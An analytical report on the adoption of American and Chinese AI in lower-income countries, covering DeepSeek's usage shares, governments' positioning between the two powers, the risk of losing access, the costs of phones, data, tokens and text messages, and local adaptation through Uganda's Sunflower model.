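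The table combines these shares with Microsoft's estimates of how many people aged 15 to 64 used any AI in the second half of 2025. The last column multiplies the two, which assumes that DeepSeek's share is a share of users.

| Country | DeepSeek's share of AI use | People who used any AI | Implied share of people who used DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
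| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Iran | about 25% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Syria | about 23% | 7.1% | 1.6% |
| Niger | 11–14% | 9.3% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Zimbabwe | 11–14% or 17% | 7.6% | 0.8–1.3% |
| Ethiopia | 11–14% or 18% | 6.8% | 0.7–1.2% |
| Uganda | 11–14% | 6.8% | 0.7–1.0% |

Whichever newspaper figure is right, about 1% of working-age people in these four African countries used DeepSeek. The national figures are also less precise than they look. Ethiopia and Uganda both get Microsoft's pooled East African figure for AI use, and Niger has the same figure as eleven other West African countries, including Nigeria.

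Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has banned its staff from using DeepSeek's products. Its president, Brad Smith, used the findings to argue that Chinese subsidies let companies undercut American ones, and that development banks should help pay for data centres and electricity in Africa. Microsoft's interests do not make the estimates wrong, and the RAND researchers, using different data, also found large Chinese gains in Africa. But Bright Simons, an analyst at the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, told the *Financial Times* that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to establish whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead on the continent. He is probably right about individual countries, because the underlying data are so thin.

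### Preference or availability?

DeepSeek is most popular where other AI services are hard to get. American companies restrict or withhold their services in Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran, partly because of sanctions, and China blocks many foreign websites. DeepSeek's popularity in these places is therefore almost no evidence that people prefer Chinese AI. The RAND researchers' observation that Chinese services did best in countries politically close to China has the same weakness, because many of those countries have poor relations with the United States and so have fewer American services.

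ChatGPT is available in nearly all African countries. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's adoption there to its being free, while Western services require credit cards or paid upgrades. This can't be the full explanation, because ChatGPT also has a free version that needs no card. Microsoft also mentions that Huawei, which built many of the continent's phone networks, promoted DeepSeek and worked with operators to include it in their services.

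Phones may be just as important. ClickOrlando reports that in many places DeepSeek's popularity coincided with its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Someone who buys one of these phones can start using DeepSeek without comparing it with other chatbots. But cheap Chinese phones and free chatbots both do well where people have little money, so they could be popular in the same places even if neither caused the other. Microsoft's estimates also infer phone use from Windows computers, so they are poor evidence about the effect of default settings on phones.

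People's choices are a better guide to their preferences where both countries' chatbots are free and easy to reach. There is some anecdotal evidence from Indonesia, an upper-middle-income country. Damar Juniarto, who runs an AI research institute there, told The Wire China that none of the students he had worked with at ten universities used DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen every day, and that they relied mainly on ChatGPT. Alibaba had offered Juniarto free training and credit for using Qwen, but only for university staff and researchers. Familiarity with ChatGPT, which was available first, could explain the students' habits as easily as any view of China. Microsoft found that very few people used DeepSeek in South Korea and Israel, where people already had AI services that suited them.

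### What people think of American and Chinese AI

Pew's spring 2025 survey also found that a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Only three of those countries, India, Kenya and Nigeria, are lower-income, so the medians mostly describe richer ones. Trust in a government as a regulator is also different from trust in its companies, and it doesn't determine which chatbots people use. France's Le Chat gets most of its traffic from within Europe, even though the EU was the most trusted regulator.

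Nobody seems to have published an experiment in a lower-income country that separates the effect of a chatbot vendor's nationality from that of its quality. Such an experiment could show everyone the same answers, tell half the participants that the company was American and the other half that it was Chinese, and compare how many would use it. The best available evidence is interviews, mostly with people in the industry. The Wire China found fewer qualms about Chinese AI in Southeast Asia than among its Western critics, and some people there thought American AI was just as bad. A think-tank researcher in Jakarta said Indonesian developers rated Anthropic's Claude as better but would "always pick the cheapest one".

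Some effects of a vendor's origin are hard for users to notice. Juan Lavista Ferres, the chief data scientist of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, said that DeepSeek is good at maths and coding but answers political questions differently from American models. The Wire China tested NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims that DeepSeek developed with the Malaysian company Zetrix. Zetrix advertises it as an alternative to systems that rely on secular Western data. When a reporter asked about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, NurAI's reply matched the Chinese government's justifications. Many of NurAI's intended users would presumably object, but they would find out only if they asked about the subject.

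### Officials who won't pick a side

Governments have to think about a vendor's home country more than individuals do, because the United States and China both want them as partners. In August 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, rejected the idea that his country must align with Washington or Beijing (van Rooyen, 2026, *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral*). South Africa is an upper-middle-income country with minerals that both powers need, so it is in a stronger position than most poorer countries.

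For South Africa, staying neutral has mostly meant dealing with both China and the United States. ITWeb, a South African technology site, reported that Malatsi's delegation agreed on a visit to China to advance a memorandum on AI cooperation. In July 2026 the science minister, Blade Nzimande, met his Chinese counterpart at an AI conference in Shanghai, according to allAfrica's *South Africa, China Deepen AI and Science Partnership At Global Summit* (2026). In November Malatsi joined the president's delegation to Silicon Valley, according to Patel's *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley* (2026). The government was then redrafting its national AI policy. In the earlier draft, it had acknowledged that dependence on rival superpowers left the country exposed, according to TechCentral.

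The United States has begun to make it harder for countries to work with both it and China on AI. Its Pax Silica declaration, launched in December 2025, commits signatories to cooperate on chips, energy and minerals for AI. It had 24 signatories by August 2026, according to TechCentral. They include India but no African country. China leads a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, and about ten of its 29 founding members are African, including South Africa. The American declaration includes the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and Kazakhstan, the only country known to belong to both, has drawn American criticism.

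Malatsi says that the Chinese-led organisation imposes no binding commitments. He adds that South Africa has not been invited to join Pax Silica, though he would consider an invitation on its merits. Pax Silica is not legally binding either, but TechCentral predicts that investment and chip allocations will follow membership. If so, South Africa could lose out on both by staying neutral, even if its government never refuses anything.

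Malaysia, also an upper-middle-income country, has welcomed both American and Chinese AI but has been careful about official ties to Chinese companies. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister announced that the country would adopt Huawei's AI chips and use DeepSeek as a national model. Two days later, the trade ministry said the government had neither reviewed nor endorsed the project. According to The Wire China, Malaysia's 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its AI partners but no Chinese company. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, said that an agreement with Alibaba and Huawei would attract American attention "in a not-so-positive way". Officials seem to have worried more about how Washington would react than about what Chinese AI might do in Malaysia.

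### Losing access

A ministry has a practical reason to care where its supplier is based, because the supplier must obey its own government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Lawfare, an American law and policy site, described these events in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

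A nineteen-day interruption affecting only the newest models would cause little trouble for a student, but it could be much worse for a hospital that had built its records system around one of them and had no tested replacement. Companies can also leave a country for good. OpenAI ended its service in China in July 2024, and Wang and Siler-Evans found that this made almost no difference to ChatGPT's growth elsewhere. A company that can lose a market that large without harm has little commercial reason to fight for access to Malawi.

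This risk adds to L, the possible loss in the earlier rule. An invented example shows what a sensible ministry might do. Suppose a sudden cut-off would cost it 150 in emergency rebuilding, but only 20 if it kept a second system ready, and that keeping one ready costs 5 a year. If q is the yearly chance of a cut-off, the backup is worth having when

150q > 5 + 20q

which means when q is above about 3.8%. A backup from the same country may be useless, because one order from Washington or Beijing could stop both suppliers at once. So a ministry that buys from both countries may not be making a political statement, just as Safaricom had good reason to add Nokia to its network and keep Huawei.

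Chinese suppliers present similar risks. China has restricted exports of some AI technology, including video-recommendation software, since 2020, so Beijing has legal tools like Washington's. It can also shape what Chinese models will discuss. The companies themselves pose a more immediate risk. The Wire China reports that the newest models in Alibaba's Qwen family are available only by subscription. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, has published a model under a licence that gives it a share of particularly profitable uses. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still let people download their models.

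Nobody can take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded. Foong Chee Mun, who runs the AI laboratory of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, prefers downloadable models for this reason, calling them "something that you can control". But if the maker stops publishing new versions, the ministry must find another supplier or fall behind. The ministry also needs powerful chips to run a large model, and the best ones are American designs subject to American export rules. YTL trained its own models on Nvidia chips while learning from research that Chinese laboratories had published.

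### What the two export programmes have delivered

The American and Chinese governments both promote their companies' AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help groups of American companies sell complete AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with support from federal lenders. China's new five-year plan promises to develop open-source AI, and President Xi Jinping has offered to share it with other countries. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, notes that Beijing has long prioritised expanding AI in Africa, while much of the American activity there has come from private companies.

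Judging by announcements of AI cooperation, China looks well ahead of the United States. Wang and Siler-Evans searched both countries' embassy websites and found 401 Chinese announcements and 304 American ones from 2015 to May 2025. About 22% of the Chinese announcements involved several countries, compared with 10% of the American ones. Counting each announcement once per partner country raises the totals to 1,257 for China and 473 for the United States. By 2024, Chinese embassies had made announcements with 113 countries and American embassies with 91.

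These totals count a lecture the same as a research centre, and the researchers did not check whether the announcements led to anything. Much of the evidence about what they led to comes from Southeast Asia. The provincial government of Guangxi, in southern China, put 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) into an AI cooperation centre in Kuala Lumpur with Zetrix. The centre has a showroom of Chinese products and helped launch NurAI. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent say they have 37 groups of data centres in Southeast Asia, compared with 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, though not all of the Chinese ones can run AI.

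American companies have sold more to the Malaysian government itself. Its digital ministry is giving civil servants more of Google's AI tools and runs training programmes with Microsoft and Oracle. These are ordinary commercial deals, and nothing suggests that they depended on Trump's order. American officials have put more effort into Pax Silica. In March 2026 the State Department said it hoped to allocate $250 million to a minerals fund for that initiative. Even if Congress approves the money, it will pay for mines and refineries before any AI service that a poor country can use.

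China's larger presence has not yet brought it many customers either. In Indonesia, a company that sells Huawei's cloud services had signed up 60 to 80 clients, about ten of whom were interested in AI models. An unnamed representative of a large Chinese technology company told The Wire China that weak regulation and low demand were holding back its AI business there, and compared its efforts to "dropping an ice cube in a hotpot".

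## How far does cost decide?

The main American and Chinese chatbots have free versions, so price gives individuals little reason to prefer one to another. Cost can still keep people from using any chatbot, because even a free one requires a phone and mobile data. The table lists six layers of cost and who usually pays for each.

| Layer | Who usually pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or computer | The user, or an employer | A typical smartphone costs about 60% of a month's income in low-income countries |
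| Mobile data | The user | About 2% of monthly income in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024 |
| Subscription | Firms, and individuals who want more than the free version | $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus when it launched in 2023 |
| Fee for each use | The developer, often with a donor's money | $0.04 per patient for Penda Health's AI Consult |
| Computing for a self-hosted model | The developer or ministry that runs it | Roughly $2.50 an hour to rent one AI chip |
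| Staff time | Firms, clinics and ministries | Training people and checking the system's answers |

### Phones and data

The World Bank's figure of 60% compares with about 4% in high-income countries. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that an entry-level smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa cost $39 in 2024, or 26% of monthly GDP per person. The World Bank priced a typical smartphone in the poorest countries, whereas the $39 phone is among the cheapest and the region includes better-off countries such as South Africa.

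Estimates of affordability also depend on how researchers measure income. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) compares prices with GDP per person, which includes company profits and government spending that never reach most households. Prices are much higher relative to the incomes of poor people. At the end of 2025, an entry-level phone cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76% of their monthly income, according to GSMA (2026). Across all low- and middle-income countries, the share was 44%, down from the 48% GSMA had reported a year earlier.

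A phone that costs 76% of one month's income takes only about 2% of income over three years, if it lasts that long, but it is hard to find the money all at once. Some sellers therefore let customers pay in instalments and lock the phone if they stop paying. The World Bank cites an estimate that access to this kind of credit is worth as much to the average user as a rise of 3.4% to 6% in yearly income.

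Taxes add to the price. In 2009 Kenya removed its 16% value added tax on handsets, and the World Bank says this increased handset purchases by more than 200% and penetration, the number of phone subscriptions relative to the population, by 50% to 70%. The penetration figure may be a misreading of an older industry study, in which penetration rose from 50% to 70%. The tax cut alone can't explain the rise in purchases. Removing a 16% tax lowers the price by at most 14%, so each 1% off would have had to add more than 14% to sales. M-Pesa was spreading at the same time and gave Kenyans a new reason to own a phone. The tax cut probably did help, since the mobile money taxes in Uganda and Ghana also put people off. Kenya brought the handset tax back in 2013.

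Data seems cheap compared with a phone, but many young Africans told Restless Development that its cost limited their use of AI. A bundle that takes 2% of the average income takes 6% of the income of someone who earns a third of the average. Written questions use little data. If each answer used 50 kilobytes, a generous estimate for a few paragraphs of text, one gigabyte would cover 20,000 answers, though someone who has run out of data can't ask any questions. Voice messages, photographs and app updates use far more.

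Clinics and small offices that want a fixed line face higher prices. In low-income countries, a fixed broadband plan with a five-gigabyte limit costs 29% of average monthly income, about thirty times the share in high-income countries.

### Paying a foreign company

Few people in these countries can afford a subscription priced for Americans. Countries classed as low-income in the year to June 2026 had average incomes of at most $1,135 a year per person, or about $95 a month. A $20 monthly subscription would therefore take at least a fifth of average income in all of them, and about 5% at the top of the lower-middle-income group.

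Exchange rates can quickly make this worse. In mid-2023 a dollar cost about 460 naira in Nigeria, and a year later it cost about 1,500. OpenAI's $20 subscription rose from about 9,200 naira to 30,000, which was then the whole monthly minimum wage, although its dollar price had not changed.

Some people who have the money for AI services still can't pay for them, because AI companies usually want a credit or debit card that works abroad. In 2022, when Nigeria was short of foreign currency, several banks cut the amount customers could spend abroad on a naira card to $20 a month, and some then stopped such payments altogether. The World Bank reports that firms in developing countries may struggle to get foreign currency or use credit cards to buy tokens, the units by which AI companies charge developers. Leading firms can often work around this, but smaller ones can't.

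Payment problems also affect the choice of model. A Chinese model that costs a fifth as much as an American one is no use to a programmer whose card fails on both providers' sites. An open-weight model avoids the problem only if the programmer has a computer that can run it or can rent one in local currency.

### Free offers through phone companies

Phone companies already collect money from millions of people who have no bank card, which makes them useful partners for AI companies. In July 2025 the Indian operator Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an American AI search tool. That October, its rival Reliance Jio began offering customers on certain plans 18 months of Google's AI Pro subscription. OpenAI then made ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan than Plus, free for a year in India without going through an operator.

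It is too early to know whether use lasted. The first Airtel subscriptions ended in July 2026, and the first Jio ones run until spring 2027. No published study seems to have followed customers after a free period ended, and counts of downloads or sign-ups don't measure continued use.

Evidence from older free offers is mixed. In 2016 the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which campaigns for cheaper access, surveyed mobile internet users in eight countries, partly about plans that let people open certain websites without paying for data. It found that 88% of the people who used such plans had already been online before, so the plans brought few new people to the internet. The Indian AI offers probably bring few new people online either, since anyone who can use them already has a smartphone and a data plan.

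The economist Pascaline Dupas found a more lasting effect in an experiment with mosquito nets in Kenya. Households that received a large subsidy on a new kind of net were more willing to pay for another one a year later, apparently because they had learned how good it was. People could learn the value of a better chatbot in the same way by using it for a year. But chatbot users, unlike the net buyers, can go back to a free version.

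### What firms say holds them back

Evidence of what firms say about cost comes mainly from the World Bank survey that Elwyn Davies and colleagues analysed in *Adopting Fast and Slow*. The survey covered 3,813 formal firms with at least five employees in six countries, and each firm that did not use AI had to name one main reason. Lack of knowledge and high cost were the most common reasons, ahead of concerns about privacy or security. Neither was the main reason for more than about 30% of these firms, so at least two fifths had some other main reason.

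The averages weight each country equally, so a third of the total comes from Mexico and Thailand, both upper-middle-income countries. The survey also leaves out informal businesses, which are the majority in Nigeria and India and have less money. Any that had considered AI would probably mention cost more often.

It is surprising that firms call AI "too expensive" when free chatbots exist. Some may not know about the free ones, so their complaint about cost is partly a lack of knowledge. Others may be thinking of business software or the work needed to reorganise their records. In India, 23.4% of firms used AI but only 3.5% paid for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 42.7% and 23.1% in the United States (Basu, 2026, *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*). If all the firms that paid for AI also used it, about 15% of Indian users were paying, against 54% of American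 users. Most Indian firms that adopted AI did so without paying for it, so the price of a subscription can't be what stopped the other three quarters.

Low wages give firms another reason not to pay. If a clerk costs a firm $200 a month for 160 hours of work, a $20 subscription must save 16 hours of the clerk's time a month to pay for itself. For an American employee who costs $5,000 a month, it must save only 38 minutes. Heeks described the same problem with government computers in Africa around 2000. A firm in Lagos can therefore be right that a subscription is too expensive, even if the software works as well there as in Chicago.

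Many firms may not adopt AI even at a low price, because they don't expect it to help them. About 12% of Thai firms used AI, and 80% did not expect it to make them more productive, according to World Bank figures reported in bangkokbiznews' *เวิลด์แบงก์ชี้ ‘AI ไม่ต้องใหญ่ ชู ‘Small AI’ ปลดล็อกเศรษฐกิจไทย* (2026). The Bank's chief economist for the region argued that Thailand doesn't need large AI systems and should fit the technology to local data and needs.

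Firms also differ in how well they can use AI. The World Bank describes a trial that gave small business owners in Kenya an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. It improved the results of businesses that were already doing well and worsened those of businesses that were doing badly. An owner who can't tell good advice from bad may lose more by following bad advice than by paying for the subscription. Training helps, though it takes staff time. In a three-month programme for young businesses, workshops on how other firms had organised their work around AI increased the number of ways participants used it by 44%.

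### A bill for one million farmers

Developers can calculate their costs more exactly than most firms can. A hypothetical service might answer farming questions for one million people, each of whom asks four a month. For each question, the program sends the model 1,000 tokens, of which 900 are instructions and background notes in English and 100 are the question itself. The model returns 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. In a month, the service sends 4 billion tokens and receives 800 million.

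OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model, cost $1.25 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received when it came out in August 2025. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model that DeepSeek also runs for customers on its own machines, cost $0.28 and $0.42 that autumn. The monthly bill for GPT-5 would be

4,000 × $1.25 + 800 × $10 = $13,000

and the same sum for DeepSeek gives about $1,500.

To host a model itself, the service might rent two AI chips at $2.50 an hour each, or about $3,650 a month. That would be enough to run a fairly small open-weight model, with one chip to spare at quiet times. Two engineers at $2,500 a month each would bring the total to about $8,650.

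The language of the questions also affects the bill. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Common English words usually get one token each, but words from languages that are rare in the tokenizer's training text get many. In 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap. OpenAI published token counts for one short text when it released GPT-4o in 2024. The Gujarati version fell from 145 tokens to 33 and the English one from 27 to 24, which cut the ratio between them from more than five to about 1.4. Smaller languages may still need far more tokens than English.

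The right-hand column of the next table assumes a language that needs three times as many tokens as English and has its own script. The instructions stay in English, so only the token counts for the question and the answer triple. The prices of text messages and calls are round estimates of what a large customer might pay a local operator.

| Monthly cost | English | A language with its own script and three times the tokens |
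|---|---|---|
| Closed model (GPT-5) | $13,000 | $30,000 |
| Hosted open-weight model (DeepSeek V3.2) | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Self-hosted model, with engineers | $8,650 | $8,650 |
| Replies by text message, at $0.005 each | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| Three-minute calls, at $0.02 a minute | $240,000 | $240,000 |

Text messages cost far more than any of the models. A 150-word answer has about 900 characters. A text message holds 160 characters of the basic Latin alphabet but only 70 if it contains any other character, and slightly fewer when a long answer runs over several messages. The answer needs six messages in English and 14 in Amharic or Hindi. Yoruba is written in Latin letters, but a single ẹ in a message triggers the lower limit. The service could save money by cutting every answer to one message, which would cost $20,000 a month, but it is hard to give safe instructions for spraying a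 pesticide in 70 characters.

WhatsApp is much cheaper. Under the prices that its owner, Meta, introduced in July 2025, a business paid nothing to reply within 24 hours of a customer's message. That would remove the $120,000, but it would pass costs on to the farmers, who would need smartphones and data, and exclude those who have only a basic phone. The service would also depend on Meta, which can change its prices and decides what kinds of chatbot may use the platform.

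How much the model's price matters depends on the channel. A start-up on WhatsApp that uses DeepSeek instead of GPT-5 saves about $11,500 a month, enough to pay four more engineers at the salary assumed above. That fits the Jakarta researcher's remark that developers there always pick the cheapest model. For a service that sends text messages, the same switch cuts total costs by less than 9%, so its managers might reasonably pay for a better model.

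A service of this size wouldn't save money by hosting its own model instead of paying for a hosted open-weight one. The fixed costs of self-hosting would exceed DeepSeek's charges until the service handled about 24 million questions a month, and it would need more chips for that volume. A ministry might still prefer to host a model to keep farmers' data in the country or to protect itself from losing access to a foreign service. If the machines were in the country, it would also have to keep them running through power outages, which about three quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report.

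The bill doesn't include the cost of checking the answers. If agronomists spent two minutes on each of a random 1% of answers, they would work about 1,300 hours a month, or eight full-time jobs. At $800 a month each, eight agronomists would cost $6,400 a month, more than four times as much as the DeepSeek model. A service can easily drop these checks to save money, because farmers wouldn't notice.

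Some models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and companies charge for it at the same rate as text received. If GPT-5 used 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per question, the closed-model bill would rise from $13,000 to $53,000. Developers can reduce this cost by choosing a lower reasoning setting, but the answers may be worse.

### Which costs will remain

Models have become cheaper since these 2025 prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has fallen about 13-fold a year. This figure is based on the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of maths, science and games such as chess. On one set of PhD-level science questions, the cost of scoring 75% fell from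 about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

At that rate, the farming service's $13,000 bill for a closed model would fall to $1,000 in a year if it always switched to the cheapest suitable model of the same quality. But the total cost of a service that replies by text message would fall only 9%, from $133,000 to $121,000, and a service that uses calls would save less than 5%. On WhatsApp, the model would soon cost less than the people who check it.

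The price of a given level of AI ability falls more slowly as that ability gets older. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year after two years, perhaps because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths test and 3.2-fold on another. It also finds that running the best models has become more expensive, so developers who always upgrade to the newest model may never pay less.

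Nobody has measured how fast the price of good farming advice in Hausa is falling. A cheap model that matches last year's best model on English science questions may still write poor Hausa, so a Nigerian developer may have to keep using an expensive one. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured what customers pay, which can be less than the cost of providing the service while investors cover the difference. Prices could rise again if AI companies stopped selling at a loss.

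For individuals, free chatbots can't get any cheaper, though their makers may use the savings to offer better models or higher limits. Phones, however, are getting more expensive, partly because of AI. Data centres need the same kinds of memory chip as phones, and GSMA reports that memory cost over twice as much in early 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. Prices then rose another 80% to 90% in the second quarter of 2026, making memory at least 3.6 times as expensive in under a year. Memory makes up more of the cost of a cheap phone, so the cheapest models have been affected most. Worldwide smartphone shipments fell 20% in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier (Pham, 2026, *Global smartphone shipments fall 20% as memory costs push up prices*).

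GSMA had hoped for a $30 smartphone, which it estimated would make devices affordable for almost 1.6 billion people, but it now describes that price as out of reach. GSMA and a group of African operators and manufacturers had agreed to test $40 phones in six countries in 2026. GSMA's *Pioneering affordable access in Africa* already warned that memory prices were making cheap phones harder to produce. GSMA represents operators, who gain customers when phones get cheaper, but the fall in shipments supports its account.

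Higher smartphone prices will probably leave more people with basic phones, on which they can use AI only through text messages and calls. A donor or ministry that wants to reach them will have to pay operators for each message or minute, and cheaper AI models will barely reduce that bill.

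## What does local adaptation change?

An answer sent to a basic phone is of little use if the phone's owner can't read the language or act on the advice. Most AI systems suit people who write English or another major language, own a smartphone and live near a well-equipped clinic or school. The World Bank argues that countries must adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions. Adaptation can narrow the mismatch between a system's design and local conditions, which Heeks called the design-reality gap, but its cost depends on how much developers change the system.

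### Four ways to adapt a system

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to write instructions that the program sends to it with every question. They might tell a farming chatbot to keep answers short and recommend only pesticides on sale in Kenya. Developers can also add local documents, such as the agriculture ministry's planting calendar. The program searches them for passages that resemble the question and sends the best matches along with it. A small team can do this in weeks if the documents are already digital. In the farming service costed earlier, such instructions and passages account for $4,500 of the $13,000 monthly bill for GPT-5. Neither helps much if the model handles the farmer's language badly.

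Developers can also change the interface, for example by offering a voice service. One program turns speech into text, the model writes an answer, and another program reads it aloud. Each step can add errors. If the speech program gets 95% of words right and its errors are independent, it transcribes a ten-word question perfectly only about 60% of the time, and the error may be in an important word, such as the name of a disease.

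Qian (2026), in *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？*, describes Shennong Zao, a voice adviser that a team at China Agricultural University designed for small farmers in Kenya, who can ask it questions in Swahili or English. The team had learned in China that small farmers dislike long answers and often leave out part of the question, so its model uses the farmer's region and the time of year to work out what they probably mean. Stewart Collis of the Gates Foundation, which supports the project, said that women beekeepers in the Indian state of Bihar went from not knowing how to use a voice app to competing to ask it questions in about ten minutes. He also said that in some places where the foundation works, about 60% of farmers still have basic phones, so a service has to reach them by calls or text messages, which cost more.

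Developers can change the model itself by continuing to train an open-weight model on text in local languages. This requires programmers, rented chips and, above all, text in those languages.

The most expensive option is to build a model from scratch. The South African company Lelapa AI did this with InkubaLM, which has 0.4 billion parameters and covers Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa. It was trained on about 2.4 billion tokens, including some English and French, while the largest models are trained on trillions. A small model can run on a cheap device, and its developers control everything that goes into it, but training on so little text limits the facts it can learn. The World Bank thinks most developing countries may not need their own foundation models and can adapt open ones.

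### Sunflower in Uganda

Ugandans speak about 40 languages, and most chatbots handle few of them well. When researchers asked ChatGPT in Acholi how to apply for a Ugandan passport, it answered as if the question were about distances. Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, worked with the government on an alternative called Sunflower, released in October 2025. At the launch, Sunbird's chief executive said that big technology companies would not cover these languages because they were "not economically viable", according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media.

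*Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 into two models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Much Ugandan writing has never been online, so the team scanned out-of-print books, school textbooks and dictionaries. It also transcribed over 500 hours of talk shows from the local radio station Simba FM and matched Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse, though some used archaic language. For languages with little text, the team used a translation program to produce more from English. After cleaning, it had about 750 million characters, or very roughly 100 million words.

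The team first trained Qwen 3 to predict the next token of the Ugandan text. They then trained it on about 3,000 examples of instructions with good responses, three quarters of them translations. Finally, they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers to make it less likely to invent facts or repeat the same word endlessly.

The first stage for the larger model took eight hours on eight chips, which cost $160 at $2.50 per chip-hour. This excludes failed attempts, later stages and staff time, but computing was still a small part of the job. Finding books, negotiating with a radio station and paying translators took much more effort.

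To test the result, Sunbird worked with Makerere University to translate 100 English sentences, on subjects such as banking, childbirth and farming, into each of 31 languages. It scored each model by how much the short runs of letters in its translations overlapped with those in the human translations, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | 0.435 | 0.357 |
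| Sunflower 14B | 0.419 | 0.366 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.408 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.354 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.308 | 0.237 |

Sunflower had the best score in 24 of the 31 languages. The larger version averaged 0.400 across both translation directions, about double the 0.192 that Qwen 3 averaged without the extra training. Sunflower's lead over Gemini was larger when translating into Ugandan languages than from them. Sunbird designed the test itself, and a language model wrote the English sentences, which are probably tidier than what people type. The score is also a poor measure of safety, because a translation with the wrong dose may differ from the correct one by a single character.

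Sunflower did much worse on knowledge. On exam questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, its larger version got 41.7% right, compared with 64.8% for GPT-4o. Guessing among the four answers would give about 25%, close to the scores of Qwen 3 (28.2%) and InkubaLM (24.0%). InkubaLM scored only 25.4% even in Swahili, the one language of the three it had been trained on. A clinic might therefore do better to use Sunflower as a translator for a stronger model than to ask it for medical advice. Volunteers also found that Sunflower rarely understood slang, answered questions about things that did not exist, and sometimes replied to Dopadhola speakers in Acholi, a related language with more training text.

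### Why Qwen, and then Gemma?

Sunbird's developers also tried tools from Meta and Google and found that Qwen handled Ugandan languages better, according to the French broadcaster RFI's report *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (allAfrica, 2026). Their published scores only partly support this. Before any extra training, Qwen 3 beat Google's Gemma 3 on one measure of translation and lost on another, and both were nearly useless at translating. On the exam questions, the older and much smaller Gemma 2 scored 38.0%, ten points more than Qwen 3. But Sunbird needed a model that would learn well from new text, and tests run before the extra training can't show that.

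Sunbird has used Gemma for newer work. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) gives practical reasons. The small Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can learn from speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. RFI, by contrast, reports that Sunflower's developers chose a Google model for another project because Sunflower had given answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions.

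Both accounts could be true, but Sunbird AI has not stopped using Qwen. Its Hugging Face page lists recent Sunflower versions built on Gemma 4 and on Qwen 3.5, and it probably would not have released a Qwen version if it wanted to avoid Chinese models. This fits better with Munga's view that African developers choose whatever suits the task and would use a competitive American product just as readily. RFI describes a similar approach at Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform that uses a Chinese model for routine work such as sorting documents and Western models for complex or sensitive cases.

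Sunflower's political answers are still a reason for care. The China Media Project asked it questions in Luganda, three times each. Its answers were balanced on Taiwan's history but described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and rejected the description of Xi Jinping as a dictator. They were also uncritical of Uganda's own rulers. When asked why members of parliament earn so much, the model answered that they worked hard and that high pay attracted talent. Alibaba's Qwen models readily mention public anger about these salaries, so Sunflower's answer probably came from the Ugandan training and not from Alibaba. The China Media Project worries that governments could use local models to control information in languages that global companies neglect. Nobody has shown that Uganda's government asked for such answers, and official speeches and news in the training text could have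 produced them by accident.

There is little evidence of how many people use Sunflower. Uganda's Ministry of ICT has called it "the ChatGPT for Uganda" but lists only "more than five" languages. Sunbird already had 25,000 professionally translated sentences in the five it names, so Sunflower probably works best in those. RFI reports that Sunflower gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in over 30 languages, but doesn't say how many farmers. Download counts on Hugging Face vary widely and are a poor measure of users. One copy of Sunbird's page showed 869 recent downloads for the 14B version and 36 for the 32B version, while an earlier copy showed 3,680 for the 14B version.

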